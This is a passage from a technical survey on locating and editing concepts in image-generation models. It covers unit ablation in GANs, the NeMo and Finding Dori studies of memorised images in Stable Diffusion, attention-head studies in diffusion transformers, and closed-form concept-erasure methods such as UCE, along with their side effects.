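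Bau and colleagues also forced units on. They took 20 units that produce doors and set them to the same high value at one position in various pictures of churches. When the position was on a building, a door often appeared, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and its size, orientation and material suited that building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The later layers evidently combine the signal from these units with information about the surroundings to determine whether a door appears and what it looks like.

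Switching off units can also repair pictures. People looked at the ten images that activated each unit most strongly and flagged 20 units whose images had obvious flaws, which took about ten minutes. Zeroing those units improved FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Raters preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for the random units. The test used pictures in which the flagged units were highly active, so the improvement for an average picture would be smaller.

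### Copied training images in Stable Diffusion

Some diffusion models reproduce a training image almost exactly when given its original caption, whatever the seed. In the terms used earlier, nearly all the starting noise falls in a single basin. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 captions already known to cause copying. Some captions produced exact copies, while others produced "template" copies, which repeat an object or layout from the training image but vary otherwise.

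The value layers of cross-attention pass information from the text to the image. The search covered only those in the contracting path and the middle of the U-Net. Blocking the value layers in the expanding path had barely affected copying, and zeroing neurons in the convolutional layers had not stopped it.

The method, NeMo, has three steps.

1. **Measure the copying.** When a caption causes copying, the network's first prediction is similar for every seed. Hintersdorf and colleagues subtract the starting noise from the first noise prediction, do the same for other seeds, and compare the results using SSIM. A caption counts as memorised if its score exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for ordinary captions. This takes one denoising step per seed, so it is cheap to repeat.
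2. **Collect candidates.** They zero every neuron whose activity for the caption is more than five standard deviations from its usual level. If the score is still too high, they lower the limit by a quarter of a standard deviation, add the most active neurons in each layer, and try again.
3. **Shorten the list.** They switch the candidates back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. Any candidate that can return without pushing the score above 0.428 comes off the list.

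The third step reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for exact copies, and from 674.5 to 21 for template copies. For exact copies, the median results were:

| Neurons zeroed | Similarity to the training image | Similarity between seeds | Match to the caption (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons in the same layers | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Neurons found by NeMo | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

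The two similarity columns use SSCD, the copy-detection measure. Switching off the right neurons stopped the copying, and the model made varied pictures that still fitted the caption. Hintersdorf and colleagues traced 28 captions to a single neuron each, and two-thirds of the exact copies to five neurons or fewer. Template copying was spread across more neurons, with about a third of those captions involving 50 or more. Similarity to the training image is a poor measure of template copying, because it was only 0.04 before any neurons were zeroed.

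Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. A single neuron in a value layer outputs one number for each token of the caption, which is far too little to describe a photograph. Some of these neurons were also involved in copying several different images. One affected pictures of people and another affected podcast covers, and together they accounted for 17 percent of the exact copies.

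Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, give a mathematical account that helps explain why blocking this trigger works. They assume an idealised network that has learned one pair of caption and image very well. Given the caption and pure noise, the network's estimate of the finished latent is already close to the training image's latent, x*. Without the caption, the estimate is close to μ, the average of all the training latents. Guidance with scale w combines the two into approximately

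μ + w(x* − μ)

From the first step, guidance therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the training image from the average one. That step's output is the next step's input, so the caption soon influences even the prediction that doesn't receive it. Cutting off the text signal prevents this process from starting.

Reversing the sign of the neurons' activity worked no better than zeroing it, and reducing the activity without zeroing it did not fully stop the copying. Guidance may have amplified the activity that remained. By the formula, if the weakened neurons still moved the prompted estimate a fifth of the way from μ to x*, a guidance scale of 7 would turn that into 1.4 times the full distance. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the real network may not respond in proportion to the neurons' activity.

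Zeroing up to 750 of the neurons NeMo found caused no significant loss of image quality on ordinary captions. The test measured quality with FID and a similar metric, which would not reveal changes to the picture from any one seed.

NeMo shortens its list by keeping a neuron only if switching it back on, with the others still off, brings the score above the threshold again. So if an image has four neurons on its list, silencing only three of them leaves the score above the threshold. Someone who silenced the four one at a time would probably conclude that none of them mattered.

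### What an ablation shows about location

All five NeMo researchers later argued, with Antoni Kowalczuk, that they had not found where the images are stored. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the images remained in the weights after the pruning and that the model could still produce them from other inputs.

They also compared NeMo with Wanda, the pruning method described earlier, which here deletes the weights that respond most strongly to a memorised caption. The two methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven attention modules it searches, while Wanda selected weights in the corresponding parts of all seven. This is weak evidence on its own, because NeMo searches value layers and Wanda searches feedforward layers, so they could not have selected the same weights.

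Each method was also inconsistent with itself, which is more telling. When different inputs led to the same image, the weights a method chose overlapped about as much as they did for captions of different images. Wanda's overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was above 0.8 outside the first layer, but that figure is misleading because a layer where it chose no neurons counted as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where NeMo chose most of its neurons, the overlap was about 0.6.

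An ablation shows that an output depended on certain units for a particular input, with the rest of the network intact, but it does not show that those units store the content. Suppose that a picture appears whenever the signals from units A and B add up to at least 1, and that later layers do all the drawing. One caption sets A to 1 and B to 0, and another input does the reverse. Zeroing A stops the picture for the caption but not for the other input, and it leaves the layers that draw the picture unchanged. If a third input sets both units to 1, zeroing either one alone has no effect, although both carry the signal.

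This distinction also reconciles *Finding Dori* with *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025), which reports that memorisation tends to depend on a few attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, whereas the effect is spread over many heads when one concept in a prompt crowds out another. A few heads could easily be essential for a caption to trigger a copied image even if the information needed to draw the image is spread across the network.

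Kowalczuk and colleagues favour the view that memorised images are spread throughout the model. When they retrained all the weights to produce different pictures instead of the copies, only 2 percent of the memorised images could be recovered. Training a LoRA for the same purpose failed. These results fit their view but don't establish it. Retraining the whole network could also erase something stored in one place, and the LoRA might have failed because it was too restricted to learn the new behaviour.

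Switching off units tied to a broad concept can also harm unrelated concepts or fail to remove the intended one. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that zeroed 23 neurons identified with Van Gogh. This removed his style but also degraded unrelated concepts, because the neurons were involved in those concepts too. Zeroing 14 neurons identified with dogs didn't stop the model from drawing dogs, because other neurons could still produce them. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes the first problem as a general limit on locating concepts in neurons, since a single neuron may carry information about several concepts. Researchers who want to remove a whole concept therefore often retrain or rewrite weights instead.

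An ablation also needs a check for general damage. When Turri and colleagues zeroed the massive activations, whole pictures collapsed, so the loss of a dog from such a picture would not be evidence that those activations were specific to dogs. *GAN Dissection* and NeMo both used random units as a control, which rules out that switching off any 20 units or any four neurons would have the same effect. Random units are a weak control for importance, however, because most units have little effect on the picture. A stricter control would zero units that are equally active but tied to something else, and check that the original object survives.

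### Heads and blocks in diffusion transformers

In recent work on transformers, researchers often look for attention heads tied to particular content instead of single neurons. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can pass different information from the text to the image. FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks with 24 heads each, or 1,368 heads in all.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, measured how strongly each attention head connects the image to the word for a concept. They scored each head by its average attention from image tokens to the word, over the 5 percent of positions where that attention is highest. Across 1,500 prompts covering 100 kinds of object, the top 5 percent of heads, about 68, accounted for 78.2 percent of the total score.

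They then set the attention paid to one word, "nude", to zero in selected heads. Doing this in the highest-scoring 5 percent of heads removed the nudity. Doing it in the lowest-scoring 99 percent did not, so the remaining 14 or so heads were enough to convey the word's meaning. This is a better design than ablation alone because it tests blocking the word in the highest-scoring heads and, separately, in nearly all the others. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures for one concept. The heads also kept working normally for every other word, so the experiment shows where the word's influence enters the image rather than where the model stores its knowledge of bodies.

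Zhang and colleagues built a safeguard that weakens attention to any word whose pattern of scores across the heads resembles that of a risky concept. On 100 sexually explicit prompts, it reduced detections of exposed body parts to 45.9 percent of the original number, which was better than the six methods they compared it with. Some detections may have remained because the safeguard missed some words, or because the content also reached the image in other ways.

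Whole blocks show a similar pattern, and its strength depends on the concept. Zarei, Basu and colleagues ranked the blocks of three models by how much a concept's words change the image tokens (*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, 2025). Their measure includes both the attention a word receives and the size of the vector it adds. They then gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", and the other blocks the original, such as "the Batman walking through a desert". This disturbs the network less than zeroing, because the blocks still receive an ordinary prompt.

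In FLUX.1, withholding the concept in this way affected copyrighted characters, famous places and celebrities much more than animals, evidently because information about animals enters through more blocks. In SANA, a smaller model with 10 blocks, most concepts depended on a narrow set of blocks, while the information was more spread out in PixArt-α, which has 28.

The number of blocks involved also varied between artists' styles. Withholding the artist's name from four of PixArt-α's blocks made about 80 percent of the styles unrecognisable to an automatic measure, but Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. The 80 percent figure probably depends a good deal on the cut-off for recognising a style. In a separate test with six blocks chosen by the ranking, the average style similarity fell only from 0.85 to 0.78. Trying every run of six neighbouring blocks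 found one that lowered it to 0.77, so the ranking did nearly as well as that exhaustive search.

Both studies trace a concept through the words that name it, so they can miss information that has moved elsewhere in the text. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found such a shift in newer models, including FLUX.2, where image tokens attend much more to template tokens, the standard text placed around a prompt, than to the words that describe the picture. According to the paper, attention heads that use the template tokens carry the object's identity. Other heads mainly connect image tokens with one another, and silencing even a small fraction of these broke the picture into incoherent patches.

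Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, show how much the effect of switching off a head can depend on the text encoder. They trained small transformers from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In a version that represented each word by a fixed random vector, stopping a single head from attending to the words for the spatial relation cut layout accuracy from 67 to 33 percent. Stopping another head from attending to the words for shapes cut shape accuracy from 90 to 76 percent. Doing the same to other heads had almost no effect.

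Wang and colleagues also found that the first of these two heads uses the word for the relation to mark where in the picture an object should go, and the second uses that mark to fetch the right shape. To check this, they fed the first head's output directly into the second, which then attended to the correct word from the marked positions. Without that output, the second head's attention showed no clear pattern. This test is much stronger evidence than an ablation alone because it shows what passes between the two heads.

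A second version of the model used T5, a pretrained language model that mixes information between words before the image network receives them. It learned the task about as well, but hiding the words for the spatial relation now made little difference, because T5 had already copied the relation into the words for the shapes. Hiding the second shape word lowered the scores for correct shapes, correct colour of each shape and correct layout by 50 percent each. An experimenter who hid only the word "above" might wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. The T5 version was also more sensitive to wording. Adding "the" before the second object lowered its layout accuracy from 81 to 50 percent, while the version with random vectors went from 84 to 86 percent.

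### Looking for directions instead of units

A unit is only one way to divide up a layer, and the part that matters may be a combination of many units. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, look for such combinations in LoRAs that copy their training images. They use the singular value decomposition to split a LoRA's weight change into separate components:

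ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

As in the CosPert formula, v is an input direction, u an output direction and σ a gain. Yu and colleagues compare these directions with the strongest directions of the original model's weight matrix. A component's score is

a = ‖P_L u‖² · ‖P_R v‖²

where P_L and P_R keep only the parts of u and v that lie within the original matrix's K strongest output and input directions. The score is 1 if the component lies entirely within those directions and 0 if either u or v lies entirely outside them. For an m × n matrix, a random component scores K²/(mn) on average. With K = 500 and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, that is 0.25.

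The main hypothesis is that components with high scores adapt abilities the model already has, while those with low scores carry details of particular training images. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained LoRAs on data in which 50 images each appeared 50 times, which made copying very likely. They then split each LoRA into the components that scored at least as high as a random one and those that scored lower. The higher-scoring components produced good pictures, with no more copying than the original model. The lower-scoring ones still copied training images and produced worse pictures.

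This test has an advantage over NeMo's because it tests each half of the weight change separately. But it measured copying by CLIP similarity, which can miss fine detail. The main experiments used SSCD, and by that measure a good deal of similarity remained after the low-scoring components were removed.

| Training images | Model | SSCD, full LoRA | SSCD, low-scoring components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
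| Pokémon | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Pokémon | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Art | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Art | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Kowalczuk and colleagues count an image as copied when its SSCD similarity is above 0.7. All six averages are below that threshold, one only slightly. The pictures also matched their prompts better in most cases, and their aesthetic scores were similar or higher.

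Some of the improvement could come from making the whole weight change smaller. Removing components does this, and so does a gentler version of the filter, which multiplies each component by its score. Turning down a LoRA's strength would also bring its pictures closer to the original model's and might reduce copying, but the main comparison does not include a LoRA turned down by an equivalent amount. The split test is some evidence against this explanation, since the low-scoring half still copied when used by itself, but the two halves may not have been equally strong.

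Yu and colleagues also filtered 20 publicly shared LoRAs for Flux, including ones that imitate well-known characters and celebrities. Ten people compared the results with those of four other methods and judged the filter the most effective at suppressing the protected content in all 20 cases. The training images were not available, so this test could not measure copying directly.

This kind of removal has a better chance of working in a LoRA than in a complete model. If the original model never learned the images, only the LoRA's weights contain them, so deleting the right part of the LoRA can remove them completely. The main experiments do not test whether other inputs could still produce the images after filtering, a test that NeMo's pruning failed.

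## Rewriting weights to change or remove one concept

In model editing, the editor specifies what one layer should output for one kind of input, then solves for a weight change that produces this output while changing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. Such an edit can remove watermarks from nearly every picture a generator makes, or stop it from drawing a cartoon character. But related concepts usually change too, because they overlap in the layer's input. A long series of edits can also ruin the model.

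### A layer as a memory

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) edits GANs that each generate one kind of picture, such as churches or faces. It treats a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the vector of activations entering the layer at one image position, and the value v = Wk is the pattern the layer produces around that position. For a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and a 3 × 3 filter, a key has 512 entries and a value has 2,304. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys, so changing the value for one tower-top key changes tower tops throughout the generator's output.

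If the keys all had length 1 and lay at right angles to one another, the matrix Σ v_i k_iᵀ would return every value exactly. Real keys overlap, so Bau and colleagues treat the trained matrix W₀ as the one that minimises the total squared error, Σ‖v_i − Wk_i‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W₀C = Σ v_i k_iᵀ, where C = Σ k_i k_iᵀ

The matrix C records how strongly the keys use each input direction. Now suppose that a key k* should return a new value v*. The edited matrix W₁ must satisfy W₁k* = v* exactly and otherwise keep the squared error as low as possible. This constraint adds one term, containing an unknown vector Λ:

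W₁C = Σ v_i k_iᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W₀ leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk*ᵀ, so

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k*

Every row of the change is a multiple of d, which makes it a rank-one edit. The condition W₁k* = v* then gives Λ = (v* − W₀k*)/(d·k*). For any other key k, the output moves by

(v* − W₀k*) · (d·k)/(d·k*)

Every side effect in this layer therefore points in the same direction as the intended change or in the opposite direction, and the ratio (d·k)/(d·k*) determines its size. Real layers contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues keep the direction d from this derivation and find Λ by numerical search.

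For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose that the key (1, 0) should return (0, 1) instead. If C is also the identity, d is (1, 0), and the edit also changes the output for the key (0.6, 0.8), because that key partly overlaps with (1, 0). Using d = (1, −0.75) leaves that output unchanged, since the dot product of d and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

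| Key | Original output | Plain edit, d = (1, 0) | Protective edit, d = (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), protected | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), unlisted | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The protective edit damages a key that the plain edit did not affect, so protecting listed concepts can shift damage to unlisted ones. The weight change also has to be 25 percent larger. Protecting one key at an angle φ to the target multiplies the size of the change by 1/sin φ, and the angle here is 53 degrees. At 10 degrees, the change would be nearly six times as large as in the plain edit. A real layer has hundreds of input directions, so an edit can often put the extra change in directions where it affects few pictures. Estimating C from many pictures helps to find these directions.

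### Watermarks, crowds and tree-towers

Bau and colleagues tested rank-one edits on StyleGANv2, a GAN trained on photographs of churches. Some of its pictures contained text resembling the watermarks on stock photographs. Of 1,000 pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units most closely tied to the text removed all the middle watermarks but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left four and began to distort the churches. After marking the text in only ten pictures, the researchers made a rank-one edit to one layer that removed all 90 watermarks with little change to the rest of the picture.

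Other edits put crowds of people in front of buildings and made trees grow out of towers. These edits don't require training photographs of trees growing out of towers, because the generator can already draw both parts. When an edit replaced domes with trees, 49 percent of dome pixels became tree pixels, and the rest of the picture barely changed, with an LPIPS (perceptual difference) of 0.03 outside the domes. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples converted only 10 percent of dome pixels and raised the LPIPS to 0.31. With so many weights free to change, the network can reproduce the examples without learning a general rule. Training only one layer, but letting its weights change in any direction, converted 41 percent of the pixels at an LPIPS of 0.45, so most of the edit's precision comes from fixing the direction of the change.

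The method was less effective at adding open-mouthed smiles to a face generator. It raised the share of smiling faces from 78 to 84 percent, slightly less than full fine-tuning did, but it changed the area outside the mouth a tenth as much. After an edit to a kitchen generator, adding a window dimmed the reflections on a table instead of brightening them.

### Editing the path from text to image

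In a text-to-image model, the natural place for such an edit is cross-attention, where two matrices turn each text vector c into an attention key and an attention value. (Both are outputs of the memory in the sense used above. The text vector is its key.) Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit both matrices with a method known as UCE. It takes a set E of concepts to change and a set P to preserve, and minimises

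Σ_E ‖Wc_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc_j − W_old c_j‖²

The solution needs no training:

W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

To remove an artist's style, the editor sets the target output v* to the old output for a general word such as "art", W_old c_art. To suppress nudity, the editor sets v* to the old output for an empty prompt. To change a stereotype, the editor adds adjustable amounts of the vectors for words such as "male" and "female" to a profession's vector before computing v*. Across 35 professions, this reduced the average deviation from an even gender split from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 is perfect balance. One edit takes less than a minute.

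Calling the matrix inside the inverse M, the formula rearranges to

W = W_old + Σ_E (v_i* − W_old c_i)(M⁻¹c_i)ᵀ

For a single concept, this is a rank-one edit again, with M in place of C. In the 2 × 2 example, listing (1, 0) for change and (0.6, 0.8) for preservation gives exactly the direction (1, −0.75). Unlike the rank-one derivation, UCE does not require the target to reach its new value. If the editor also lists (0, 1) for preservation, no matrix can satisfy all three requests, so the formula spreads the error across them. The target returns (0.18, 0.82) instead of (0, 1), while the protected keys return (0.3, 1.1) and (0.24, 0.76). If the editor lists too few concepts, M has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes the usual remedy, an extra term that makes the inversion possible and also helps preserve other concepts.

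Fine-tuning reaches the same goal by repeatedly running the image network and adjusting its weights. In *Degeneration-Tuning*, Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023) generated 800 to 1,000 pictures of an unwanted concept, cut each into a grid and shuffled the pieces. They then trained the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce these scrambled pictures when a prompt named the concept. Ordinary pictures got only slightly worse, with FID rising from 12.61 to 13.04, but training took about 60 passes through the training pictures on a machine with eight graphics processors.

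Gandikota and colleagues compared UCE with ESD-u, which fine-tunes every weight in the U-Net outside cross-attention. They removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. On average, a classifier recognised the object in 78.2 percent of pictures before removal, 2.6 percent after UCE and 12.6 percent after ESD-u. Recognition of the other nine kinds rose from 78.2 to 79.8 percent with UCE but fell to 63.2 percent with ESD-u. For nudity, fine-tuning reduced detections by 64 percent and UCE by 49 percent, but fine-tuning also changed ordinary pictures more. A concept removed by either method can sometimes reappear, as the memorised images in *Finding Dori* did.

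### Side effects on neighbouring concepts

The ten objects in that test included golf balls, churches and French horns, which have little in common. Tests with more closely related concepts have found more damage. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, removed concepts such as "cat" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then asked for similar ones, such as tigers and cheetahs. They did the same with artists. An automatic classifier recognised the requested object or artist in these percentages of pictures:

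| Removal method | Removed object | Similar objects | Removed artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

UCE preserved similar objects best, but it left the removed object recognisable in two out of every five pictures. The comparison is fairer for artists, because UCE and MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with small trained adapters, removed the chosen artist's style about equally well. UCE did less harm to the styles of similar artists.

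Recognition rates do not measure damage to picture quality. After "cat" was removed, a model trained on human ratings scored pictures of similar animals lower for freedom from artefacts. The average fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE's tigers were usually still recognisable as tigers, but had as many visible flaws as those of the more aggressive methods. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also preferred the quality of the original model's pictures.

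Amara and colleagues added tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve. This improved pictures of the similar animals, but some artefacts remained and cats gradually began to reappear. The UCE formula predicts the same compromise, because the target moves a smaller part of the way to its new value when more protected vectors are close to it.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, report larger losses with more complicated prompts. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car". They tested six removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four pictures per prompt. For concepts that should have survived, CLIP classification accuracy fell from 92 percent to 67 percent with UCE and to between 53 and 58 percent with the others. The concepts most similar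 to the target lost the most. For example, removing "blue couch" with any of the six methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair. UCE's loss of 25 points is much larger than the 2 points in Amara and colleagues' object test, probably because these prompts require the right attributes as well as the right object.

Removing an object also made its attributes more likely to appear on another object. Saha and colleagues used prompts that paired a removed object and its adjective with a second object, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". The second object took on the adjective in 35 percent of the original model's pictures. After removal, this rose to 52 percent with UCE and 61 percent with SPM, with the other methods in between. The edit removes the bench from the picture, but "wooden" is still in the prompt, and attention maps for one such picture show that word's influence shifting to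 the bird.

A better choice of direction can reduce the harm. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) introduces CARE, a method that changes activations instead of weights but uses a direction of the same form as C⁻¹k*. CARE records the attention values of the target and of several concepts to keep, then removes the part of each prompt's values that lies along the adjusted direction. Upman and colleagues compared it with AdaVD, which uses the unadjusted direction, by removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.5 to 19.4 with CARE and to 20.3 with AdaVD. They also measured how far pictures of other concepts moved from the original model's, using FID. It was 4.4 with CARE and 5.7 with AdaVD for Mickey Mouse, and 2.0 and 2.3 for dogs. When they removed Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE preserved other concepts better than AdaVD but removed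 Mickey less thoroughly.

Both methods include a gate that switches the edit off for text that does not resemble the target. In the 2 × 2 example, a gate would leave the output for the key (0, 1) mostly unchanged, because that key is at right angles to the target. A fixed change to a linear layer cannot do this, because its effect is always proportional to the input.

### Current diffusion transformers

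In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tested closed-form edits on newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. They compared UCE and LocoEdit, which edits only the layers most relevant to a concept, with their own method, BLOCK. They used each method to remove styles or objects, and counted a removal as successful if an image-and-language model did not recognise the concept in the results. Even an unedited model has some success by this measure, because the judge recognised the requested styles in the unedited FLUX.1's images only 31.8 percent of the time.

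| FLUX.1-dev | Style removal succeeds | Objects still recognised | Object removal succeeds | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.2% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| LocoEdit | 66.5% | 83.4% | 35.8% | 91.2% |
| UCE | 67.4% | 76.6% | 87.5% | 82.3% |
| BLOCK | 88.6% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 96.6% |

Relative to the unedited model, neither closed-form edit removed styles from FLUX.1, and UCE's style edit lowered object recognition by nearly 19 points. UCE did remove objects, but recognition of the other objects fell by 13 points. FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, so these failures may partly reflect the difficulty of adapting methods designed for older models.

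BLOCK replaces a layer between the text encoder and the image network with a wider one in which only 32 features are active at a time. It then rewrites the output weights of the features that respond to the unwanted concept, so that they return what an empty prompt would. This separates concepts better than editing the original matrix, but BLOCK does not do better on every measure. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed objects more often than BLOCK (84 percent versus 68 percent), while BLOCK kept other objects recognisable more often (93 percent versus 82 percent). BLOCK also worked less well for styles missing from the replacement layer's training prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it removed 53 percent of those styles, compared with 71 percent of the styles in the training prompts.

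Fine-tuning can change ordinary pictures less than UCE does on these models. On a standard set of prompts that tend to produce nudity, FLUX.1 gave 605 nudity detections. UCE reduced them to 173 but worsened FID from 21.3 to 30.7. EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method, reduced them to 199 with an FID of 21.8, and BLOCK reduced them to 153 with an FID of 22.8. The earlier result on Stable Diffusion was the opposite.

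### Many edits to one model

Damage from accumulated edits can look steady or sudden, depending on the measure. Gandikota and colleagues removed up to 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion in a single calculation, then generated pictures from ordinary captions.

| Artists removed | LPIPS from the original pictures | FID | CLIP score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.4 | 31.4 |
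| 10 | 0.13 | 15.6 | 31.5 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 15.1 | 30.1 |
| 500 | 0.44 | 72.4 | 21.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 85.5 | 16.8 |

Each increase in the number of artists moves the picture from a given seed further from the original. The population scores hardly change up to 100 artists, but they collapse by 500. There are no measurements between those points, so the collapse could be a sharp threshold or a steep slope.

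The design also makes it hard to attribute the result to the number of edits alone, because the preserved set contained the rest of the 1,000 artists and so shrank from 900 names to 500 between the same two rows. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion's early versions have 768 entries, so one matrix cannot satisfy 1,000 independent constraints exactly. With half the names redirected to "art" and only other artists on the preserved list, the best-fitting matrix probably shifted ordinary words toward "art" too. Other closed-form methods may have higher limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one, EMCID, that scales to more than 1,000 simultaneous edits.

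Removing concepts one after another does damage much sooner. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion to remove 12 styles or 12 objects in sequence. The first removal worked well, but after a few removals the model was rapidly losing unrelated concepts, and after 12 it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Removing all the concepts together, starting from the original weights, preserved far more. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with closed-form edits. As they removed up to ten styles in sequence, scores combining removal and preservation dropped sharply for UCE and LocoEdit but declined gradually for BLOCK.

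Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the growing distance between the edited and original weights. In sequential removal this distance kept rising, but when they removed all the concepts together it stayed nearly constant, however many there were. They support this with a bound on the loss L for the concepts to be kept:

|L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ)| ≤ ‖∇L‖·‖Δθ‖ + ½‖H‖·‖Δθ‖²

Here ∇L is the gradient and H measures curvature. The bound allows more damage as the weights move further, but it does not predict a collapse. Lee and colleagues measured very small curvature near the original weights, which by itself implies little damage. The serious harm probably begins further away, where the curvature may be larger, or comes from small errors that build up over the denoising steps. The direction of the update also matters. When Lee and colleagues made each update perpendicular to the directions of closely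 related concepts, those concepts survived much better. The protective edit in the 2 × 2 example works on the same principle.

One reason to solve for all the changes together in closed-form editing is that a separate calculation for each change treats the already edited matrix as the original, so it preserves any damage done so far. It can also undo earlier removals unless they are on its list. However, Saha and colleagues found that removing 63 variants of a couch one at a time, such as "red couch" and "large couch", suppressed couches more effectively than removing them all at once. They measured only how often the couch appeared in that comparison. If successive edits move the weights further, they could easily remove more of the target and more of everything else.

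The results also depend on how closely the edits are related. When Amara and colleagues removed a concept together with its synonyms, similar concepts had an average artefact score of 78.3, better than the 71.9 after removing the concept alone. Removing it together with an unrelated concept gave 71.4.

### Language models as weight editors

All these methods use a formula or training to choose the weight change. In November 2026, Zheng and Zheng proposed using a language model instead (*Perceptual Weight Space Programming for Diffusion Super-Resolution*). GPT-6 Astra would read an image-restoration model's code, inspect selected weights and sample pictures, and suggest changes. After each suggestion, a test system would run the restoration model and keep the change only if automatic quality scores improved. GPT-6 Astra would have 1,020 attempts, and the accepted changes could alter at most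 three layers and less than 0.1 percent of the weights.

The apparent results in the paper's tables, including a 72 percent human preference for pictures restored with GPT-6 Astra's edits, are not measurements. Zheng and Zheng write that their completed experiments "do not test an LLM editor or a diffusion model" and that the full diffusion and human studies are still needed.

The experiments used a numerical search over three output biases in two small networks, with 4,611 and 6,147 weights. When the input photographs had an artificial colour shift, the search corrected much of it; in the larger network, the distance from typical colours fell from 0.98 to 0.42. When the photographs had no colour shift, the same search made new pictures worse, raising the distance from 0.19 to 0.42, even though the score guiding the search improved. This happened because the photographs used for feedback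 had different colours from those used to define "typical". A language model working from automatic scores could make the same mistake, and nobody has yet tested whether it would choose better edits than a numerical search.

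## Turning a weight change up gradually

The most direct way to look for jumps is to generate pictures from weights θ + sΔθ at increasing strengths s, keeping the direction Δθ, the seed and the prompt fixed. In most published sweeps, the picture changes gradually over a moderate range of s, then becomes exaggerated or loses its subject's identity. The change is usually uneven, and much of it often occurs within a small part of the range. It is still unknown whether any of these steep stretches is a true jump, because the sweeps use too few steps or seeds.

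### Finding a direction

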